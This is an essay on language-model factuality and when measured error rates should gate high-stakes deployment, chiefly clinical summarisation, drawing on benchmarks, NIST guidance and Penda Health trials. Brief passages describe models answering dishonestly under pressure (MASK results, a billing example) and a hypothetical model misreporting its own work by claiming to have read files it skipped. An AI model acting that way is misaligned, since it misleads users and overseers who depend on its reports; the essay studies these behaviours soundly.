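# Verifiable factuality and the decision to deploy generative models

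## What factuality means and how it can be verified

Factuality is the degree to which a language model's statements about the world are true. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. Professionals now use these programs for work in which a false statement can hurt someone, such as summarising hospital records or looking for legal precedents. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines factuality as a model's consistency with real-world facts. Several other properties resemble factuality but do not always accompany it in practice, so anyone deciding whether to rely on a model needs names for them too.

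A generative language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. It writes by computing a probability for each possible next word, picking one, adding it and repeating. The training text has no labels marking statements as true or false (OpenAI, *Why language models hallucinate*, 2025). Large models rarely misspell because spelling follows regular patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern, and a wrong date fits the sentence as smoothly as the right one. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of their colleague Adam Kalai, it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors partly to this training and partly to tests that reward guessing. Fluent prose is therefore not evidence of truth. Smith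 and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, cite a hospital study in which model-written discharge narratives had acceptable surface quality but contained more errors than physicians' narratives.

### Claims

A paragraph can be partly true, so checking it starts with splitting it into claims, which are single statements that can each be checked on their own. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for summaries of hospital stays and compares each claim with the patient's electronic health record. In one example, the system split a model-written summary about a 77-year-old man with acute cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts, into 30 claims. It marked 27 as supported by the record, two as not supported and one as not addressed. One of the unsupported claims was that doctors had intubated the man (put a breathing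 tube into his windpipe) because of worsening septic shock. Nothing in the summary's wording would have alerted a reader to the error, but according to the nursing notes, staff had intubated him for a procedure.

Splitting a text into claims can introduce errors. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news answers, accepts a claim only if it stands alone, is specific enough to check, makes a single assertion and keeps the meaning of the original answer. Chung and colleagues found a claim that changed the original meaning. A summary had listed several tests and then several conditions that the tests ruled out, and the software paired tests with conditions, producing the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes. Claims can also lose context they need. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example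 of a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. If this is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that he opposes regulation in health care and mark a true sentence false.

There is also no natural point at which to stop splitting a text into claims. Chung and colleagues got 4,182 units from their summaries when they split them into sentences and 9,108 when they split them into short claims. An error rate "per claim" means little unless the reader knows how the text was split.

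### Factuality, groundedness, honesty and calibration

Groundedness is the degree to which the documents a model received or retrieved support its statements. VeriFact tests the groundedness of the summary for the man with cholangitis by comparing it with his record, but the summary's factuality depends on what happened to him.

A summary can be grounded in a record and still be false, because records are sometimes wrong. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports on Rebecca Green, an Australian patient whose urologist used an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. A letter from the urologist to Green's family doctor stated that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which she had never taken. The urologist suspected the dictation or transcription but could not determine exactly how the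 statement got in. She corrected it after Green complained. If Green had not read the letter, a later summary that repeated the statement would have been grounded but false.

Her case is unusual mostly for its vivid details. In the survey reported in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020), one in five patients who had read a note about their visit reported a mistake in it, and 40% of those patients thought the mistake serious. These are patients' perceptions, and only about a fifth of the people surveyed replied, so the true rate could be quite different. But some of the corrections are hard to dispute. One patient in *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* wrote that the note listed the right foot when the problem was in the left. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their own system treats whatever is in the record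 as true, including old errors that clinicians have corrected in newer notes.

The reverse case, a statement that is true but ungrounded, is just as common. Chung and colleagues also ran their checker on summaries written by the patients' own doctors. Those doctors had talked to the patients and read notes from other wards that were missing from the dataset, so much of what they wrote had no support in the documents available to the checker, though that is no reason to think it false.

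Evaluators must also decide how much inference counts as support, and this choice greatly affects the results. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Chiranthan, 2026) scored model-written clinical notes twice. The mean hallucination rate was 35% when anything not literally in the transcript counted as a hallucination, and 9% when synonyms, standard diagnostic inference and guideline-based plans were allowed. A more permissive judge will lower any such rate, so the drop alone does not prove that all the excused statements were right, but it does mean that the 35% cannot be read as a rate of falsehood.

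The word "hallucination" obscures these differences. OpenAI uses it for plausible but false statements. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in front of it, whether or not the output is true. By that definition, a model whose training data end in 2023 does not hallucinate when it gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, although by late 2024 the answer was false. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, combines "not grounded" and "not verifiable" in one definition. The safest definition for a buyer is the broad one, in which a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Buyers should ask a vendor who quotes a hallucination rate whether it counts false statements or unsupported ones.

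A model is honest when what it states matches what it represents as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking a model a factual question several times in neutral terms and treating a consistent answer as its belief. They then raised the same matter in a prompt that pressured the model to answer falsely, and counted its statement as a lie if it contradicted that belief. For example, a model is dishonest if it answers, whenever asked neutrally, that staff intubated the man for a procedure, but writes "septic shock" when the prompt hints that a graver diagnosis would bring the hospital more money. If it also answers "septic shock" when asked neutrally, the same statement is honest but wrong.

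Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest under pressure (−0.60). They tested models from early 2025 and before, so the scores are out of date. The distinction between accuracy and honesty still matters to a buyer, since a model can do well on a test of facts and misreport those same facts when a prompt pressures it to.

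Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred claims, about eighty of them should be true. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, not of a single claim. A model can be calibrated without being right often. For example, a system that reports 60% confidence in every claim and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. A system that is right 95% of the time is miscalibrated if it always reports certainty.

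A model may also abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show why abstentions should be reported separately. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The two models have nearly the same accuracy, but 76% of the answers o4-mini gave were wrong, compared with 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

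### Two senses of "verifiable"

Someone who calls a model's output verifiable may mean either of two things.

Advance measurement means estimating a system's error rate on test cases before anyone relies on it. *One note in three* (2026), for example, covers 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote for 142 consultations. A panel confirmed 618 findings of error, some of them repeats. Grouping the repeats one way gives about 265 distinct errors, and another way gives between 352 and 529. A clinic can use such a count to choose a scribe, but a doctor cannot use it to determine whether a new note contains an error, or in which line.

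A per-answer check tests one answer against evidence before someone uses it. Rebecca Green made such a check, though slightly late, when she read the letter and knew that it was false. She did not need an error rate to do this. A lawyer can likewise look up a cited case even if nobody has tested the program that supplied the citation.

So a per-answer check can exist without advance measurement, and forecasts show that the reverse is also possible. A hospital might use a model to estimate each patient's chance of returning within thirty days. The hospital can learn a great deal about how far to trust the model by comparing last year's estimates with what happened, but nobody can check a new estimate on the day it is made.

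When a machine checks each answer, its own accuracy still has to be measured in advance. VeriFact's verdicts on sentences from model-written summaries matched the clinicians' agreed verdicts 92.7% of the time, and its verdicts on short claims matched 88.8% of the time. A hospital that installs such a checker gets a verdict on every answer, but it knows how far to trust those verdicts only because someone tested them beforehand. Advance measurement, however, describes a system only as it stood on the day of the test. *One note in three* can date its notes but cannot tie them to software versions, because no version number was available for any of the three products.

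Smith and Judeh, who work at a company that reviews hospital documentation, call these kinds of controls complementary rather than interchangeable. Checking at the bedside catches an error while the clinician can still fix it, but it takes the clinician's attention away from the patient. Auditing a sample afterwards reveals slow drift, but sometimes too late to correct the record.

### What can be checked

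Both methods need something to compare the output with, and not every output has it.

| Kind of output | What would settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Date, dose or test result | The original entry or measurement | Whether the entry is itself right |
| Quotation | The source, word for word | Whether the words keep their meaning out of context |
| Citation | The existence of the work, then its content | How strongly it supports the statement |
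| Cause or reason | A recorded reason, if anyone wrote one down | Rival explanations |
| Forecast | The outcome, later | Everything, at the time of use |
| Judgement ("frail", "a fair settlement") | The facts beneath it | How to weigh them |
| Contested matter | The points that all sides accept | Whose authority counts |

One sentence often mixes several of these kinds. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated record said that a patient's diabetes medication was increased because of worsening control. In fact, the dose was increased because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet taken place. A checker who confirmed only the dose would have passed the sentence despite its invented reason.

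A sound method needs a verdict besides true and false. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues label some content "undecidable" when web evidence does not show whether it is true. Metropolitansky and Larson exclude a sentence if readers could not agree on its meaning. An example is "They will update the policy next year" when the surrounding text does not identify "they" or the policy.

Experts also disagree about claims that look easy to check. Three clinicians judged each claim in Chung and colleagues' data. They agreed 88.5% of the time on short claims from model-written summaries, but agreement fell to 34% on those that at least one of them had marked "not supported". Part of that drop comes from the selection, which leaves out every claim that all three accepted. Even so, the clinicians seldom agreed on which claims were unsupported, and those are the claims an error rate counts.

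Checking a summary's claims also cannot reveal what it leaves out. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected ten physicians' comments on 147 AI summaries of patients' charts. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times, and hallucinated or erroneous information five times. One summary omitted that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had summarised. Every claim in such a summary could be true and grounded, and the reader would still be misinformed. The tool ran on a 2023 model with room for only a few notes at a time, so a current tool may well omit less.

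### High-stakes use

The stakes of a use are higher when an error could cause more severe harm, when that harm would be harder to undo, and when the user would be less likely to notice the error. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) include severity in their definition of a medical hallucination, which must be capable of altering a clinical decision. They also warn that users often know far too little to catch the mistake.

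In Avant's *AI scribes in practice*, doctors describe AI scribe errors that involve only small changes to the text. One scribe recorded a breast cancer on the wrong side. Another wrote olmesartan instead of irbesartan, and the line looks normal because both are real drugs for high blood pressure. Another doctor had seen a letter that wrongly said a patient had epilepsy because the word "not" was missing. A clinic can correct a letter, as Green's urologist did, but it cannot reverse an operation on the wrong breast.

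How hard an error is to notice depends on the reader as much as on the text. In Kahl and colleagues' study, one physician noticed that a summary described the narrowing of a heart valve as moderate, when it was severe according to the cardiology note, because the physician had that note at hand. An emergency doctor who had never met the patient and was reading the summary for lack of time to read the chart would have had nothing to compare it with.

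## Why measured factuality is treated as a condition of trust

An emergency doctor who reads a model's summary because there is no time to read the chart has to rely on it or go without. The case for measuring the model's errors before anyone is put in that position runs as follows:

1. Fluent text is no evidence of truth.
2. People doing high-stakes work cannot check every statement a model gives them.
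3. Nobody should act on a statement that could seriously hurt someone without evidence that it is likely enough to be true.
4. For a model's output, that evidence has to be either a known error rate or a per-answer check that is cheap enough to run every time.
5. Managers cannot sensibly set the safeguards around a model, such as the number of reviewers or the confidence an answer needs before users see it, unless they know how often the model is wrong.
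6. So nobody should rely on a model in high-stakes work until someone has measured its factuality, or has a cheap check whose own accuracy is known.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical. Models learn to predict likely text whether or not it is true, so step 1 holds quite generally. Whether step 2 holds depends on the job. A lawyer with six citations can look up all of them. A doctor with twenty patients and a thirty-claim summary for each has 600 claims to check, which would take more than three hours at twenty seconds a claim.

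Step 3 is a normative rule about what people owe to those their mistakes would hurt, so no experiment could refute it. Someone could still reasonably want a weaker rule where the alternative to an unverified answer is no help at all. What counts as "likely enough" also depends on an unstated choice about how much harm is acceptable.

Step 4 assumes that no other good evidence is available. This is an empirical assumption, although the step reads like a logical inference. Most of the serious objections are to this step.

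Step 5 is a practical claim, and some arithmetic shows its appeal. Suppose a clinic's model drafts 300 letters a day and reviewers spend four minutes on each, so reading them all takes 20 hours of staff time. If one letter in ten contains a serious error, the reviewers catch up to 30 errors a day. If one in a thousand does, they catch about one every three days, and the clinic might do more good by spending the money elsewhere. A manager who does not know the error rate cannot tell which case applies to their clinic.

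### The NIST framework

The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains an official version of this idea. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: it is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias kept in check. The chapter's diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base under the other six, and the caption calls only this characteristic "a necessary condition of trustworthiness".

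NIST is revising the framework, but the 2023 wording is still on its website. The list of characteristics seems likely to stay, since NIST's concept note for a critical infrastructure version keeps the same ones. The American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST also published a draft method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests.

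The definitions in the NIST framework, which people cite in support of factuality testing, require something slightly different. NIST, using the wording of an international standard, defines validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". A tool that answers questions about drug doses has to state true doses to meet its requirements, but one that reminds a clinician to take a patient's temperature makes hardly any factual claims, so evidence of its validity would look quite different. Accuracy, which NIST defines as closeness to true values "or the values accepted as being true", is only part of validity. NIST also calls for realistic test sets that represent the expected use, and leaves the exact thresholds to human judgement.

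The framework therefore supports requiring evidence that a system does what its use demands, which includes measured factuality only when the use demands true statements. It also includes no argument for the hierarchy, so that argument has to come from philosophers.

### Warranted trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long complained that public debate asks how much people trust institutions and hardly ever whether those institutions deserve it. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture to auditors, she mocked the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. Many buyers can be wrong, including 500 hospitals that bought the same AI scribe. Trust is worth having when it goes to the trustworthy, and people need evidence of the other party's honesty, competence, reliability and motivation to place it well.

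Some philosophers would object to the word "trust" here. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, whether natural or artificial. This objection matters little to a hospital, which needs to know when reliance is warranted, whatever one calls it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a more important distinction between well-grounded and justified trust. Trust is well-grounded only if the trusted party is trustworthy, but it can be justified even when that party is not. A hospital that tested a system carefully was therefore justified in trusting it even if the system later performed badly, while one that bought a system on the strength of a demonstration was not justified even if it performed well.

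Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, turned these ideas into definitions for AI. They define trust in a model relative to a "contract", a specific commitment such as "every drug in this summary is in the patient's record". A person trusts the model if they believe it can meet the commitment and accept the risk that it will not. The model is trustworthy with respect to that commitment if it can meet it. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, which can be tested by changing how good the model is and seeing whether the trust changes too.

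If a vendor quietly replaces a hospital's summariser with a worse one, doctors whose confidence came from the tidy layout of the screen will stay just as confident. Their trust was therefore unwarranted even while the old model was working well. Doctors whose confidence came from a weekly count of errors, or from looking up each claim, will become less confident. This is the best argument for step 4, because it explains why evidence has to depend on the errors the model actually makes.

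Jacovi and colleagues also allow that someone may come to trust a model by understanding its reasoning and finding that it matches what good reasoning should look like. But this requires grasping the model's true reasoning, which hardly any user of a large language model can do. If the model writes a plausible explanation of its own reasoning, that explanation may also be false. *Trust in AI* (2022) goes further, arguing that interacting with a model as a black box is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that insight into its workings is neither. It formalises step 5 by treating trustworthiness as the estimated probability that the model will keep a commitment, given its observed behaviour, and combining this with the risks to decide how closely people should be involved, on a ten-level scale that ends in full independence for the model.

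An overall error rate may not be enough to judge whether to trust a model, because it doesn't show where the errors fall. Jacovi and colleagues imagine two models that are each right half the time, one at random and the other mostly on cases of a recognisable sort. The second is far more useful to anyone who knows the pattern, since they can use it on those cases and ignore it elsewhere. They also note that trusting a model because of its test results means trusting the test. The labels must be correct, conditions must not have changed since the test, and the metric must measure what the model is being trusted to do. A model's score on trivia questions, for example, is weak evidence that it will report drugs correctly in discharge summaries.

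### Outcome trials as rival evidence

A clinic could measure whether patients do better instead of counting false statements. Much of the evidence on this comes from Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, do most of its patient consultations. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the patient's record to a language model as the officer fills it in and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red signal before continuing.

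Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 57 officers who had AI Consult with 49 who did not. Penda had randomly assigned the staff of 15 clinics to the two groups. The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 and covered a reported 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI Consult group, or roughly one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in that group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, funded the study, selected the physicians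 and took part in the analysis.

These results did not require breaking answers into claims. If they hold up, a clinic could reasonably adopt the tool without knowing its factual error rate, which would make step 4 false as stated.

The earlier findings have held up only partly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial in Penda's 16 clinics from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the result favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77, but the data are compatible with values from 0.55 to 1.08, where 1 means no effect. That range runs from 13 fewer failures per thousand patients to one more. Yet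 experts who read 2,000 of the records again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the group with the tool.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) suggests why records might improve so much more clearly than patients' health. In two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers saw a patient, drafted a care plan, received a model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection also showed no significant gain in the detection of disease. The study covered 660 visits, 491 of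 them with properly randomised ratings.

The physicians in Korom and colleagues' study had only the records, which cannot show a symptom that nobody asked about, so some of the 16% and 13% may reflect better notes instead of better care. Any estimate of how much would be rash, because the staff, patients and tools in Kano differed from those in Nairobi.

A clinic that relies on these trials is still relying on advance measurement, but of patient outcomes rather than factual errors. Outcome trials also have weaknesses that factuality tests don't. By one estimate that Agweyu and colleagues cite, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths. Their own result applies to one version of GPT-4o, so they call it a benchmark in time. A hospital can rerun a test of errors when the vendor changes the model, but it can hardly repeat a three-month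 trial each time.

The Nairobi teams also ran such tests. In the trial, experts read 1,000 of the outputs that came with red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed the advice only 20% of the time. Without these figures, a reader could not tell whether the flat result came from bad advice or from officers not following it.

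Before the first study, Penda's own quality team audited 100 cases from an early version of the tool. They could assess 99 and found no unsafe output, which gave management the confidence to go on. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review, in which trained physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. The dates suggest that the same early version was running then. If 7.8% was the true rate, the chance of finding no harmful output in 99 cases is about one in 3,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. More likely, the two groups of reviewers used different thresholds for "harmful", or the tool changed in between.

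The same review contains the best evidence for the objection. Hallucinations occurred in 3.4% of encounters and harmful advice in more than twice as many, so much of the harmful advice involved no hallucination. The harmful advice reached the final record in 67 encounters. In 118 others, the officer's first notes contained a risk that was absent from the final record. Deciding whether that benefit justifies the harm requires comparing the clinician's care with and without the tool, because no factual error rate measures both.

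Penda's experience also weakens step 5. Its team set the threshold for red alerts by watching clinicians. When gaps in the patient's history triggered too many alerts, the team loosened the rule so that clinicians would not start ignoring alerts. The team needed a count of alerts to do this, but it had no error rate for the rule. A count cannot show how many of the silenced alerts were correct.

### Omission and dishonesty

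A model could pass every test of fact and still mislead by leaving things out. Among the physicians in Kahl and colleagues' study, omissions were a far more common complaint than false information.

A model can also misreport its own work. Suppose a lawyer asks for every contract in a folder of forty that lets the other side withdraw after a takeover. The model correctly lists six and adds that it has read all forty, when it stopped at the thirty-first. Everything it wrote about the contracts is true, but the lawyer is relying on its claim to have read them all. Checking that claim requires a log of the files the model opened, because no reference work contains that information.

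Accuracy and honesty are therefore separate grounds for trust, as O'Neill's list of competence and honesty implies. Honesty alone is of limited use in a hospital, because a sincere mistake about a dose does as much damage as a lie. Ren and colleagues found that models under pressure can be accurate without being honest. If a model answers neutral test questions truthfully but writes what the prompt seems to want when used in a billing department, its test score is correct but doesn't predict how it behaves there. Any measurement made before deployment depends on that prediction for its value.

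These points show that a good factuality score is not sufficient for trust. The score is still necessary, because a complete and honest summary full of errors is dangerous. The same points also support more measurement, since physicians can list beforehand what a summary must contain and count what is missing, and auditors can compare a model's account of its work with the logs. NIST similarly describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristic.

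### Questions without an agreed answer

Measuring factuality requires knowing the truth, and often nobody does. Medical guidelines change, and obscure subjects may have no reliable reference. To address this, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* to judge an answer by signals inside the model that produced it.

Their method uses two models, a smaller "student" whose answers need judging and a larger "expert". Both answer the same questions, and the researchers compare the answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), counting a student's token as correct if the expert produced the same token at that point. From many such comparisons, a program called a calibrator learns which internal states of the student tend to go with agreement. After this training, the method no longer needs the expert. The student writes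 an answer, the calibrator scores each token, and a classifier combines those scores with standard measures of the student's confidence to estimate whether the whole answer is right. The researchers tested this on short computer programs, mathematics problems and multiple-choice medical questions. The calibrator's scores added useful information most clearly on the programs and the medical questions, and less consistently in mathematics. A classifier built for one subject sometimes worked in another.

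This method still needs ground truth, only at an earlier stage, so it doesn't undermine step 4. To train the classifier, the researchers had to label answers as right or wrong by running the programs and comparing other answers with references. They describe their scores as "not factuality guarantees". Agreement with an expert model is also a doubtful stand-in for truth, because a false claim that both models make would count as correct, and a true answer in different words would count as partly wrong. The method may well be useful for picking out answers for a person to review, which is how Ermilova and colleagues suggest reading its medical results, but someone would still have to measure how many bad answers it misses.

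When experts broadly agree, a panel's verdict can serve as the reference, because NIST's wording includes values "accepted as being true." The objection holds when experts disagree. No one can calculate an error rate for opinions on whether a divorce settlement is fair, and a vendor who offers one has measured something else, perhaps agreement with one set of lawyers. The incomes and house prices behind the opinion can still be checked.

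### Why people get trust without a score

Patients' trust in doctors mostly supports demanding an error rate from a machine, although the demand may seem unfair or inconsistent because patients do not ask doctors for one. Jacovi and colleagues mention a doctor whom people trust because of a long history of correct diagnoses, or a degree from a school with rigorous examinations. In both cases somebody tested the doctor against known answers, and the patient relies on the result without seeing the number.

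O'Neill notes that nobody in a complex society can personally judge every expert, so people use indirect evidence such as qualifications, professional codes, declared interests and audits. These methods are fallible but sensible, and they give professionals a reason to behave well, because bad work can bring sanctions. A model has no licence to lose, but the company that sells it can lose money and reputation. This reason for trusting professionals therefore applies to the vendor too, if the contract and the courts make it pay for errors.

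Testing is also more necessary for models than for people. A vendor can replace a model overnight, while a doctor changes little in the month after passing an examination. If a widely used model gets a dose wrong, the mistake can recur wherever that model is in use, rather than endangering only one practice's patients as a doctor's mistake would. We can also infer more from a medical degree than the examination tested, because people who can pass it usually have a good deal of ordinary competence as well. Nobody has shown that the same inference works for a model that passes the same examination.

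O'Neill also warns that measuring performance can distort it. School rankings that counted examination passes led schools to distort the education they provided, and tick-box targets can draw staff's attention away from the patient. A published factuality score would similarly tempt vendors to improve the score without making their models more factual. Kalai and colleagues made a related criticism of tests that reward models for guessing. A hospital can guard against this by testing on its own cases, which the vendor has not seen, and by not tying anyone's bonus to the score.

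### Where the condition holds

Measured factuality is not enough for high-stakes use. A system could make no false statements and still omit a transplant assessment, recommend a harmful drug or push a lender towards a bad loan.

Measured factuality is not always necessary for trust either. Despite the objections, a more general rule still holds: before people rely on a system, someone should have measured the properties that matter for their use, on cases like theirs. Factuality is one of those properties more often in some uses than in others.

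Trust clearly requires measured factuality when readers will act on a model's statements and have no independent knowledge to check them against. Examples include an emergency doctor reading a summary, a nurse looking up a dose, and a lender reading a digest of a company's debts. These readers need a known error rate, or an automatic check whose own error rate is known. An outcome trial would also help, but one of ordinary size could easily miss a one-in-ten-thousand dosing error that kills someone.

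A lawyer who looks up every case before filing does not need to know how often a generative model produces false citations in order to catch them. The error rate would still help the lawyer decide whether the model saves time, and the lawyer would need it if they stopped checking every case.

The case for replacing a factuality score with an outcome trial is strongest for tools that advise a clinician who has seen the patient. Even then, the trial can replace the score only until the model changes. If Penda changed the model behind AI Consult, its trial results would apply to a system it no longer ran, and the quickest evidence about the new one would come from physicians reading a few hundred of its outputs.

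## Setting the error rate a use can tolerate

Someone should decide how many errors are too many before physicians review a model's outputs, because physicians who read a few hundred will find some. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a Copenhagen hospital whose team had planned the workflow for an AI system that assesses knee osteoarthritis and had arranged outside validation. The team started wondering what error rate would be acceptable only after a local expert judged that the system got its first patient wrong.

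A use's tolerance is the highest error rate it can bear. People who set it after seeing a system's score, and perhaps after paying for the system, will be tempted to choose a number that the system passes. They have just as much freedom if they choose how to count errors at that stage. *IatroBench* (2026) graded medical answers from six models by the harm that their omissions could do. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13, the second-worst result. But 18 of its 125 outputs were empty and scored 4 each, although the plan registered before the test excluded empty outputs. Without them, its average would be about 0.65, the best of the six. Counting empty outputs is defensible too, since they don't help a doctor, but someone who chooses the rule after seeing the results can also choose which model ranks first.

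A hospital that wants model-written record summaries for its emergency doctors could set its tolerance in six steps:

1. Name the use and its users. "Summaries for emergency doctors who have never met the patient" is specific enough. "Clinical documentation" is not, because a billing clerk can live with errors that an emergency doctor cannot.
2. List the claims that matter, such as allergies, doses, diagnoses and the side of the body.
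3. Grade possible errors by severity, with examples of each grade.
4. List what every summary must contain, so that omissions count as errors.
5. Choose a comparator, which is whatever the doctors would use without the model.
6. Write down the pass mark, the counting rules and the names of those who agreed to them.

Patients' complaints are a good source for step 2. Bell and colleagues sorted 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes that patients found in their notes. About 28% concerned a diagnosis, 24% the medical history, 14% drugs or allergies, and 3% the wrong side of the body. One patient found an infusion dose that was wrong by a factor of ten.

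### Grading severity

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) adapts a grading scheme from medical device safety. Doctors first mark an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They then grade the harm it could do on five levels. The lowest level covers a brief injury or inconvenience to one patient, the fourth covers one death, and the fifth covers several deaths.

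The scheme combines this grade with a likelihood band, and these bands suit large deployments badly. The lowest band, "very low", covers errors that occur in fewer than 1% of notes. In a hospital that produces 10,000 notes a month, an error that occurs in 0.9% of notes would be rated "very low" but happen 90 times a month, so counts are safer to use than bands.

Severity should also reflect how easily a reader would notice the error. For its main outcome, *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* counts transcripts with an error that could affect care and that changes the meaning in a way that is not obvious on inspection.

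The share of errors counted as serious varies widely with the definition. Asgari and colleagues rated 44% of hallucinated sentences as major. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), only six of roughly 290 errors in the model's summaries, or about 2%, could have caused permanent harm. Much of this gap probably comes from the threshold, since many errors could change a treatment without doing lasting damage. A pass mark that limits "serious" errors therefore needs to define the term.

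Clinicians disagree about the risk of errors even when they have a definition. Kim and colleagues had seven annotators with medical degrees or similar expertise grade the output of five models on 20 published case reports, using a risk scale from 0 to 5. Agreement on risk was 0.347 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. In one published example, a model's timeline left out a stomach bypass operation that was an important clue to the diagnosis. One annotator flagged the omission, while two others flagged problems with dates. Because the 20 cases were difficult and the models date from 2024, the study cannot give an error rate for ordinary work today. The disagreement is still a good reason to have graders practise on the same errors and settle their differences before the test.

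Kim and colleagues also surveyed 75 professionals, of whom 70 completed the questionnaire and only 23 were physicians. Thirty-seven had encountered hallucinations. Of the 59 who rated the impact, seven called it high or very high. This is weak evidence that serious consequences are rare, because most respondents did not treat patients and they could not report errors they had not noticed. Better evidence is scarce. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. A hospital will therefore usually have to grade the errors in its own trial summaries.

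### Counting omissions

A pass mark that covers only hallucinations can miss most of the major errors. Asgari and colleagues, who all worked for the vendor Tortus AI, checked 450 notes from 18 experiments, some of which tried prompts that worked badly. Hallucinations were much more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%), but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations.

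*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in medical advice. The study tested 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools on 100 cases drawn from real questions doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, and an error counted as severe only if all three raters called it severe. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, and more than 80% of those errors were omissions. The scoring was strict and often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it.

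Hospitals can't rely on a general-purpose AI grader to catch omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) measured how well a grader separated flawed texts from sound ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The grader scored 0.811 for wrong statements and 0.575 for omissions. Step 4 therefore calls for a list of required contents.

### From a limit on harm to an error rate

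A hospital can more easily say how many serious errors it would accept in a month than what percentage of summaries may be wrong. A simple formula connects the two:

**expected serious errors reaching use = volume × error rate per answer × share of errors that are serious × share missed by reviewers**

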